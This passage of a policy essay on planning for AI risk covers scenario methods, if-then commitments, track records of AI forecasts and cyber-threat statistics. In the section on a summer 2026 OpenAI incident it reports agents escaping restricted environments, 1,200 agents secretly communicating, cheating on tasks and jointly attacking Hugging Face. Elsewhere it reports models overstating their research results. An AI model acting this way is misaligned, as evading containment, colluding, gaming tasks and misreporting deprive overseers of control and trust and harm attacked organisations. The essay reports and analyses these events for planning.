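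| AI and biological threats | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Do only a few actors have the capability? |
| AI and cyber attacks | Does anyone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so a full set would contain 32 scenarios. The paper gives the actual number as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Planners fix the dimensions first so that they don't write the same scenario over and over. The US government once used 15 scenarios for national planning, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the preparations towards it.

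The team then listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as cutting off AI systems that are already in use. Raters judge each capability in each scenario, starting with three yes-or-no gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for it?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it?

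They also score effectiveness and externalities from one to three. A capability gets the top score for effectiveness if it changes the course of the crisis. Externalities are the damage the response itself does, and the worst score is for harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. Separate scores matter because a measure can be both effective and damaging. A government that ordered every hospital offline, for example, might stop an attack from spreading but would also force hospitals to cancel operations.

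A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions:

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, no severe externalities |
| Decisive only | Changes the course of the crisis, no severe externalities |
| Do no harm | At least partly effective, costs only money and effort |
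| No substitute | Necessary and at least partly effective |
| Worst-case insurance | Necessary and at least partly effective in a scenario that threatens human survival |

Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely ends one. Most rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. Under the "decisive only" rule, however, mobilising institutions met the conditions in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use met them in 32%, more than any other capability.

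Mengesha and colleagues also found that governments would have to prepare most of these capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyber attacks (36%), where existing institutions can do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, so a government with 11 of them might still fail.

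In the pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. Where no government has tried something, the ratings are informed guesses. They say they consider the rankings tentative.

They are more interested in the agreement between the rules, because it might let a government act before it has decided how much risk to accept. But the rules agree partly because four of the five require a capability to be at least partly effective, so a capability that meets this condition in many scenarios has an advantage under all four. The order changed most under the fifth rule, which has a stricter condition. A larger trial would need more ratings and rules that differ more.

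Two of their recommendations take so little effort that they are worth following anyway. Governments should decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check which working contacts they already have with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. In the WannaCry ransomware attack and the 2007–08 financial crisis, officials built these contacts only after the crisis had begun. The hospital could also decide today who has the authority to switch it to paper records.

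### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure once a stated capability or event appears. A developer might promise that if tests show a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, it will withhold the model until certain safeguards are working. People who expect such a model next year can make the same promise today as people who expect it in 20 years.

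MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that such promises place little burden on developers until the condition is met, since until then they only have to design and run the tests. But somebody also has to be ready to keep the promise. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to know well before a threshold is reached who will act and with what authority and expertise. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents are already in force in the European Union and California, but they do little good if the officials who receive a report can't act on it.

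The main weakness of if-then commitments is that people may disagree about whether the condition has been met. Developers' published thresholds vary widely, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. METR, for instance, could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A developer under commercial pressure can use this doubt to justify carrying on. Anthropic's current policy also makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take measures that others can verify.

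Planners can reduce the problem by choosing a threshold that outsiders can observe, naming a judge in advance and deciding what happens while people disagree. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is an example of the third step. The hospital could promise to sign its monitoring contract if an open-weight model completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack in at least half its attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one in ten attempts in July, so under that rule the hospital could have waited. Neither the hospital nor a company selling monitoring could easily dispute the result, although AISI might stop running the test.

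### Getting evidence sooner

If good evidence arrived sooner, organisations would have less need to act without it. Some AI policy researchers therefore want governments to speed up its production. Governments could encourage developers to have their models tested before release, and to disclose how long the outside testers had and who paid them. They could also collect reports of harm after release and require developers to publish more about their safety practices.

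Independent researchers need legal protection too. They often have to get past a model's safeguards to find out how criminals might misuse it. Doing so breaks most developers' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for good-faith research.

A good record of incidents is useful whether AI risk is rising or falling, because it would show either change. But a demand for more evidence can become an excuse for delay, as it did when tobacco companies pointed to inconclusive studies for years to hold off regulation. A board that waits for better data should set a date on which it will decide even if the data have not arrived.

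MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing now. They think it more likely than not that this century will bring an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does most research and compresses a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They concede that progress could stall, but their case for preparing doesn't depend on their forecast being right, because much of the preparation would waste little if no explosion came and be enormously valuable if one did. They compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts.

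The comparison with home insurance works for cheap measures but is less helpful for expensive ones. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, so a homeowner can tell whether a premium is reasonable, but nobody has similar figures for an intelligence explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer preparations that improve decisions in many areas, such as training civil servants to use AI, and preparations that look good across many possible futures. They also worry that a series of modest advances might never alarm anyone enough to act, so they suggest agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of an explosion. One such event is AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers, though people could still disagree about how to measure that half.

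### Objections and replies

Critics can say that planners who claim not to use a forecast have hidden one in their list of futures. In the hospital's table, if the board tolerates at most £1 million of regret, the basic and staged plans each pass in three of the four futures, and the full plan passes in two. Suppose someone splits "risk jumps" into three futures, with the jump in the first, second or third year and the same costs in each. The full plan then passes in four of the six futures and the others still pass in three, so the full plan ranks first, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

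Repetition doesn't affect the rule that minimises the largest regret, but a single extreme future can change the result. If the board adds a disaster in which the basic plan costs £30 million, the staged plan £20 million and the full plan £10 million, the staged plan's largest regret rises from £2 million to £10 million. The full plan's largest regret stays at £4 million, so the board would now choose the full plan.

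Mogensen and Thorstad explain why it is hard to avoid weighting futures implicitly. To say that a plan works in "more" futures, planners need a way to measure how many there are, and that measure behaves much like a set of equal probabilities. Planners who compare opinions about probabilities can reply that no single opinion has to be correct, but this reply doesn't work for futures, since exactly one of them will happen. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, they chose the more severe one, and they acknowledge that their set fits a world of very fast AI progress better than one of slow progress.

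Planners still have to use judgement, but they can limit it and make it easier to see. They can fix the dimensions before writing scenarios, then check whether a different list would change their choice of plan. They can also ask how likely a jump in risk would have to be for the full plan to be worth its cost, which at least gives the board a specific number to argue about. Judging that a jump is plausible takes less knowledge than estimating its probability, so the method is more trustworthy for finding where a plan fails than for choosing a plan by counting scenarios.

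Limited budgets cause another problem. If the hospital has £3 million and finds five no-regret measures at £1 million each, it must leave two out. It can start with the measures that cost almost nothing and then favour those that help in the most futures. But Mengesha and colleagues admit that their ratings give only a rough order, and that comparing different kinds of danger requires further judgement. Ranking measures one at a time can also mislead, because a government that buys 11 of the 12 capabilities it needs may get very little for its money. The critics are largely right on this point, because a hospital that can afford either a second copy of its records or pharmacists to check its AI tool's drug doses, but not both, needs some view of which harm is more likely or worse.

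Signposts may also appear too late. The water agency could check its position every five years because rainfall and demand change slowly, but AI can change a great deal in five months. A hospital can safely wait for a signpost only if it would still have enough time to respond once the signpost appeared.

Suppose the hospital watches for new abilities in closed models. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that open-weight models match these abilities six to seven months later. That would leave enough time to arrange a monitoring contract, which takes three months. Replacing old equipment takes 18 months, so the hospital has to start that work before any signpost appears. If it watches for break-ins at neighbouring hospitals instead, it may get no warning.

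This answers the objection only for quick measures. When preparations against severe harm are slow, a hospital that assumes no direction will often do the same as one that expects risk to get worse.

### Where the three positions part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (*Why They Disagree*, 2026) looked for the sources of disagreement about AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On whether AI threatens human survival, 40.1% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about current facts and 11.1% were about values.

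The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the language models had to infer at least one unstated premise for three-quarters of the conclusions. But Koçak and colleagues point out that a separate project, which had opposing experts debate for months, also traced their disagreement mainly to causes and forecasts. If that finding is right, evidence could narrow much of the dispute.

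Koçak and colleagues did not study planning. The arguments for assuming deterioration, expecting gradual improvement and leaving the direction open come apart mainly on these questions:

1. **How often does AI surprise planners?** If dangerous abilities usually arrive sooner than people expect, plans that wait for signposts will often be late, which favours assuming deterioration. If warnings have mostly been exaggerated, the case for expecting gradual improvement is stronger. If planners are often wrong in both directions, they have more reason not to commit to either.
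2. **Is harm from AI rising?** The answer may differ between cyber attacks, biological misuse, loss of control and everyday failures, in which case an organisation might need a different assumption for each.
3. **Which error costs more?** An organisation can prepare for a danger that never arrives, or fail to prepare for one that does. Evidence can show what each mistake has cost in the past, but the hospital's board must still decide how much money, and how many delayed operations, it would accept to make a disaster less likely.

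## How well past expectations about AI have held up

Some planners have written down what they expected of AI and by when, so their expectations can be checked against what happened. The NCSC has published three dated assessments of AI and cyber attacks, forecasters have competed to predict AI's test scores, and a well-known scenario includes dated predictions. Nobody has a complete list of such expectations, so we can't calculate how often they were wrong overall, but the existing records contain large errors in both directions.

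### Three official assessments of AI and cyber attack

In January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered about the next two years. It published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025 and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028, in late 2026. Its annual review, published on 3 November 2026, also contains judgements about 2028.

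The NCSC takes its probability words from a standard scale for British intelligence analysts. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35% and "a remote chance" no more than 5%.

The table compares the main judgements. Those for 2028 come from the annual review, as given in its chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) and in two press reports, Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) and ABC News's *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

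| Question | January 2024, to 2025 | May 2025, to 2027 | Late 2026, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI make attacks worse? | *Almost certain* to increase their volume and impact | *Almost certain* to increase their frequency and intensity | *Highly likely* to increase their speed, scale and efficiency |
| Will the methods be new? | No, the threat comes from better versions of existing ones | *Highly likely* to be better versions of existing ones | AI more likely to scale up existing methods than to find brand new flaws |
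| Who will benefit? | Sophisticated uses *highly likely* to need expertise, money and good data | *Highly likely* to be a wider range of states and criminals | *Highly likely* that China, Russia and other states use AI routinely |
| How advanced will the attacks be? | More advanced uses *unlikely* before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks *unlikely* | *Highly likely* that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware |

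The 2024 judgements held up fairly well for the period they covered, which has now ended. In the year to August 2025 the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents, up from 89 the year before. Incidents in the more serious "highly significant" category rose by 50% (Jarnecki, 2025, *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*). Attackers were mostly using AI to improve existing tactics, as the NCSC had expected, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks increase over 50% in past year, UK security agency says*.

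It is hard to tell how much of that rise was due to AI. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers were using AI effectively. By that test, they used it very effectively in the year to August 2025. The following year, nationally significant incidents fell to 80, although attackers had better AI. The NCSC may have classified some incidents differently, but either way, total incidents depend on too many other things to be a good indicator of how effectively attackers use AI.

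The 2024 assessment was a less useful guide to what came next. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, or tricking people into giving away information or access. It expected organised criminals to gain very little help with writing malicious software and exploiting flaws, and saw only a realistic possibility that the most capable states would gain. Sixteen months later, it judged that the most significant development was highly likely to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. Mythos found thousands of serious flaws within another year.

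A hospital that used the NCSC's 2024 assessment to write a three-year security plan might sensibly have spent most of its money on teaching staff to spot fake emails. That plan would have suited 2024 and much of 2025, but it would still have been in force in 2026, when finding security flaws became much easier. The NCSC had assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI and advised readers to keep that assumption under review. In May 2025 it instead wrote that "technical surprise is likely."

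The 2025 assessment runs to 2027, so some of its judgements could still prove right or wrong. Others already look accurate. The NCSC expected the time attackers take to exploit newly published flaws, which was already only days, to shrink further. It also saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected organisations fits that expectation.

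The NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely, and that skilled people would have to stay involved, has held up less well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, with people making a few key decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. The NCSC was writing about deliberate attackers, so that incident doesn't strictly contradict its judgement, but it suggests that a skilled person is no longer always necessary.

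The NCSC had put the chance at roughly 30%, so one such event isn't enough to show that its estimate was wrong. A hospital that took "unlikely" to mean it needn't prepare would have made a worse mistake than the NCSC did.

fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that by December 2026 the NCSC considered any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. An AI model had broken into a well-protected test network on every run. fromIT sells security services, so it benefits from the warning, but it also says none of the NCSC's advice was new.

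It is too early to check the judgements for 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, called it "likely" that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure at scale by 2028. In November the NCSC called an AI-powered ransomware attack on such infrastructure "highly likely". The stronger wording doesn't mean that the NCSC had become more worried, because a single attack would fulfil the November judgement, whereas the June one requires many.

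### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasting contests give cleaner evidence, because the forecasters commit to numbers and the tests later produce a score. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters how well AI would do by June 2022 on two tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, report the results:

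| Test | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Many of the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. When Steinhardt repeated the contest for 2023, the forecasters were too low again, though AI experts were even lower. Steinhardt's own forecasts for that year were better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle of his expected range. He had seen how badly the first round went, which suggests that people can correct for underestimating progress once they have a record of their past errors.

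Scores on harder tests have risen even more since then. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had revised the tier since the first score, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But Astra also solved the one remaining problem in the tier that no AI model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier too easy to be useful.

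Mathematics problems have answers that a computer or an expert can check, which makes them unusually well suited to training AI. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary work: it gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while the next-best models in its comparison scored about 21%.

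The score doubled roughly four times in 13 months. A company that decided in late 2025 that agents couldn't replace its freelancers during a three-year plan would have had good evidence, but would have had to reconsider in the first year. Extending the trend would also be wrong, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%, and Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects.

Benchmarks probably exaggerate how much more often AI exceeds expectations than falls short of them. Researchers design new tests to be hard for existing models, since a test that models already pass can't measure progress. A score that starts at 2.5% has far more room to rise than to fall, and tests on which progress is slow get less attention. So although scores on FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index jumped by more, the contests are better evidence that people underestimate AI.

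### Expectations that ran ahead of events

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, famously overestimated how quickly AI would replace radiologists. In 2016 he said that people should stop training them because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

More recent forecasters have also expected progress too soon. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. A year later, *AI 2027 tracker: one year of predictions vs reality* compared 53 of the scenario's predictions with events and found that most of those about capability were running late. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in software, but the best model had reached 74.5%. Progress in computing power was also mostly behind schedule.

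The predictions about safety and security had held up better than those about capabilities. The tracker's main example is Mythos, which arrived while most of the predicted capabilities were behind schedule. A planner who noticed only the delays might have wrongly concluded that the dangers would come late too.

The *AI 2027* forecasters also pushed their dates back during 2025, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast (the date by which he thought the event as likely as not to have happened) for an AI that would write software better than the leading companies' best engineers was late 2029. Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Nikola Jurkovic's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was the end of 2029.

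Forecasts then moved earlier again. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that an AI researcher as good as a leading laboratory's own staff would arrive sometime in 2027, according to Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. The same month, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put his median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so his estimate had moved earlier by well over a year in ten months. He argues that AI's ability to speed up AI research is now ahead of what was projected in *AI 2027*, the scenario that had looked too fast in April.

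If our hospital had started a three-year plan in January 2026, all three forecasters' median dates would have fallen after the plan's end. Ten months later, their revised medians fell within it. The hospital couldn't have relied on either set of dates, but it could have learned from the size of the change. A plan that works only if one date is right is a poor one when well-informed people revise a forecast by years within a few months, whichever way they revise it next.

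The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

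In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been describing a change since October, or each advance may take more work than the last, so that AI's help keeps progress steady rather than speeding it up. Either way, the October finding is a good reason not to assume that more AI-written code means proportionally faster progress.

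Epoch AI tested a more demanding ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), also published in October. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, so a manager who relied on those would have overestimated how close AI was to replacing researchers.

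Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it. The test is strong evidence that AI could not yet do this kind of research by itself in mid-2026, and weaker evidence about 2027.

### The OpenAI incident of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents surprised people in summer 2026 mainly by what they chose to do with abilities that experts already knew about. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents first got out of their restricted environments and onto the internet in May, became more active online in June, and began breaking into other organisations' systems in July. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in late that month. Yudkowsky and colleagues campaign against building superhuman AI, so they have a reason to stress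 the worst parts, but the later investigation confirms that what happened was serious.

Barry (2026) writes for Epoch AI, in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, that expert assessments and security benchmarks had already suggested the best models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been planning since December for models with strong hacking abilities.

The agents' cooperation was much more surprising. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation on 26 August. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators writes that she first assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that one agent had started several helpers, or that OpenAI had set up a test for groups. In fact, 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. They formed large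 teams to cheat on their tasks, and 700 of them worked together on the attack.

Tests of one agent at a time can miss this kind of danger. If each of 1,200 separate agents has a 0.1% chance of getting past a barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If the agents can communicate, the one that succeeds may show the others how, and the developer may then have many escaped agents to deal with instead of one.

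OpenAI announced the incident about two months after the first escapes, and its scale took another month to become clear to the public. Even Cotra, who follows AI risk professionally, had what she called a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of the incident when she joined the investigation. A hospital that had chosen "AI agents act outside their instructions at a major developer" as a signpost would have seen it at least two months late and would at first have underestimated the incident.

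The incident changed some minds. Gans, an economist, had been optimistic about AI and had argued for waiting until there was evidence of serious harm ahead. In *It's worse* (2026), he writes that this evidence has now arrived, much sooner than he imagined, and that he sees no good options for responding. His earlier position was reasonable, but it depended on having enough time to act after the evidence came in.

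Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that people overreacted. In his view, OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which simply followed a logical path to an outside server, and commentators too readily accepted a story that makes AI companies' products look powerful. He is right that first accounts of such incidents deserve caution, but OpenAI's first account made this incident look smaller than it was. Poor restrictions also make the incident more relevant to other organisations, since a hospital, for example, is unlikely to restrict its agents better than OpenAI did.

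### Surprise about capability and surprise about harm

When AI gains an ability earlier than expected, it does not necessarily cause more harm than expected. In the year to August 2026, Mythos and its successors made AI far better at finding flaws than the NCSC had expected in 2024. That year, the NCSC counted fewer than half as many nationally significant incidents as in the year before. Constantin reports that most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods, such as exploiting known flaws and using stolen passwords, and that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four common ways.

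The NCSC's lower count of serious incidents doesn't show that the new abilities are harmless. Criminals need time to adopt them, and the count stops just before the rise in attacks in autumn 2026. Better defences or luck might also explain the lower figure. But an organisation that had forecast the number of serious incidents from the models' test scores would have been badly wrong for that year.

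Serious harm can also come from familiar methods. In June 2024, nearly two years before Anthropic announced Mythos, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. HSToday puts the cost at £32.7 million and reports at least one patient death. A hospital that planned only for new AI abilities could have missed this danger, which didn't depend on them.

Our hospital could therefore record two dates for each danger it tracks: when AI first showed the ability, and when someone first used it to harm a similar organisation. If abilities keep appearing earlier than expected while harm stays level, the hospital has reason to start slow work sooner, such as replacing old equipment, but not to cancel operations or ban useful tools. If harm starts rising before any new ability appears, it would be a mistake to wait for laboratories to report one before acting.

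## Whether harm from AI is now rising or falling

Harm from cyber attacks is probably rising, and attackers are using AI more. The trend in most other dangers is much less clear, because the available figures cover breach reports, software flaws, test scores or expert opinions, and any of these figures can rise while harm falls.

### Attacks and breaches

For most of 2026, British officials saw AI finding more software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security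 Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

The two November statements don't strictly conflict, because one is about exploitation in general and the other about attacks that use AI. But they suggest that an official warning can arrive a couple of months after the change it describes.

The NCSC attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to break into computer systems. Their makers designed them for security testing, but attackers now combine them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

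The NCSC did not publish the number of attacks, and even a count of AI-assisted attacks could mislead. Suppose a region's hospitals face 100 attacks a month, ten of which involve AI. If some attackers then switch to AI tools, 40 of the next month's 100 attacks might involve AI. AI-assisted attacks would have quadrupled while the total stayed the same, although the hospitals could still be worse off if the new tools succeed more often. The frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect, so part of the rise may come from defenders noticing more of the attacks.

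The NCSC's more reassuring findings need some care. It says that none of the weaknesses was new and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But it can describe only the attacks that people detected, and quiet attacks that use new methods are the most likely to be missed. The NCSC also warns that later frameworks may be stealthier. Good practice protects only the organisations that follow it, so the findings offer little reassurance to a hospital that still installs fixes once a month.

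The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" in the title just means artificial intelligence, because a presidential order directs the agency to use that term (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no culprits and gave no count. The US cyber security agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. American and British agencies share intelligence, so their warnings aren't fully independent, but they agree on the direction.

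Japan has published actual numbers. Companies there must report a leak of personal information to the privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering it. The regulator's figures appear in *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, and in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026):

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
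|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| April to June 2026 | under 200 a month | under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate rose fivefold between September and early October. Six leaks since April had each affected more than 10 million people, and companies reported four of them in the first 16 days of October. At the end of that month, a university hospital was among the institutions that said attackers might have taken personal data.

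These figures count reports, and a single attack can produce many. On 13 November, attackers broke into KARTE, a service that many Japanese businesses use to send information to customers, and the breach affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of them files a report, the attack will add more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received from April to mid-October.

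Double counting probably can't explain the whole increase, though. MM Research Institute, a Japanese research firm, separately tracks breaches at the providers of such services, which avoids counting the same breach once for every customer. It found fewer than ten a month until the summer and 52 in November.

Other distortions are harder to remove. Companies report a breach when they discover it, and October's publicity may have prompted some of them to look for older ones. The regulator's figures are too low because they leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Nippon.com's staff say many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count doesn't separate those from the rest. The figures also cover only one kind of harm, leaked data. A hospital that leaks its patients' addresses has a serious problem but can still treat patients, whereas one that can't open its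 records may have to send them elsewhere.

### Known flaws and exploited flaws

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker put the number at 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

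The number of flaws recorded each month seems to have jumped in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 for the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. If the trackers count in the same way, the rate since then has been about 16,000 a month. *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (Trend Micro, 2026) cites a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the full year.

A count of flaws measures how many have been discovered. When a researcher finds a ten-year-old flaw and gets it fixed, the count goes up even though everyone is safer. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other reasons for the increase that have little to do with danger, such as organisations clearing old backlogs of reports. More organisations can also register flaws now.

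Many of the newly discovered flaws are also minor. Trend Micro says the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. If the share halves while the total doubles, the number of critical flaws stays the same.

The share that attackers exploit has not halved. VulnCheck puts it at a steady 1.4% or so, which sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the total:

- 1.4% of 48,150 is about 670 exploited flaws.
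- 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400 exploited flaws.

A constant share of a doubled total therefore means about twice as many flaws that attackers actually use.

Direct counts broadly agree, although they depend on which flaws are included. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) lists 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, regardless of when they were published. By mid-November 2026, the firm's count for that year was 1,363, which is 1.5 times as many. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 1,570, or 1.8 times the 2025 figure. However, the 1,363 may include only flaws published in 2026. CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025, so in that case the number has more than tripled. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) provides a separate count, which grew by almost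 100% according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

In July the evidence had looked better for defenders. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher concluded AI was helping people to research flaws more than to exploit them. But criminals who find flaws with AI don't register them and credit the model, so the sample mostly shows what AI has done for defenders.

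Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The median time VulnCheck measured between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall may come from the surge in discoveries, because when more of the known flaws are new, more of the exploited ones will be too. The median is also a poor guide to how long a hospital can wait to install a fix. In 2025, attackers were already using 29% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, so even a hospital that never missed a monthly update would have had no time to fix them first.

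None of these figures measures the number of victims. One exploited flaw in a program that every hospital uses could do more harm than 100 exploited flaws in programs that hardly anyone runs.

### The repair backlog

Finding flaws lowers risk only if somebody fixes them, and the ability to do so varies widely. Large technology companies are coping fairly well. The NCSC's Richard Horne said in November that some were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than 1,000 in its core in a month.

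The backlog is much worse in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers but that were not marked fixed. Only about 4% of the reported flaws had a fix on record after seven months. At that rate of 31 fixes a month, clearing the rest would take 13 years.

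That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Maintainers may repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. VulnCheck also credited Anthropic with 442 published flaws by 9 November, about twice the number marked fixed. Software makers often publish a flaw only when they have a fix for it. Some of the reports may also turn out to be duplicates or harmless. But even at a rate of 442 fixes in seven months, the backlog would take several years to clear, and AI keeps finding more flaws.

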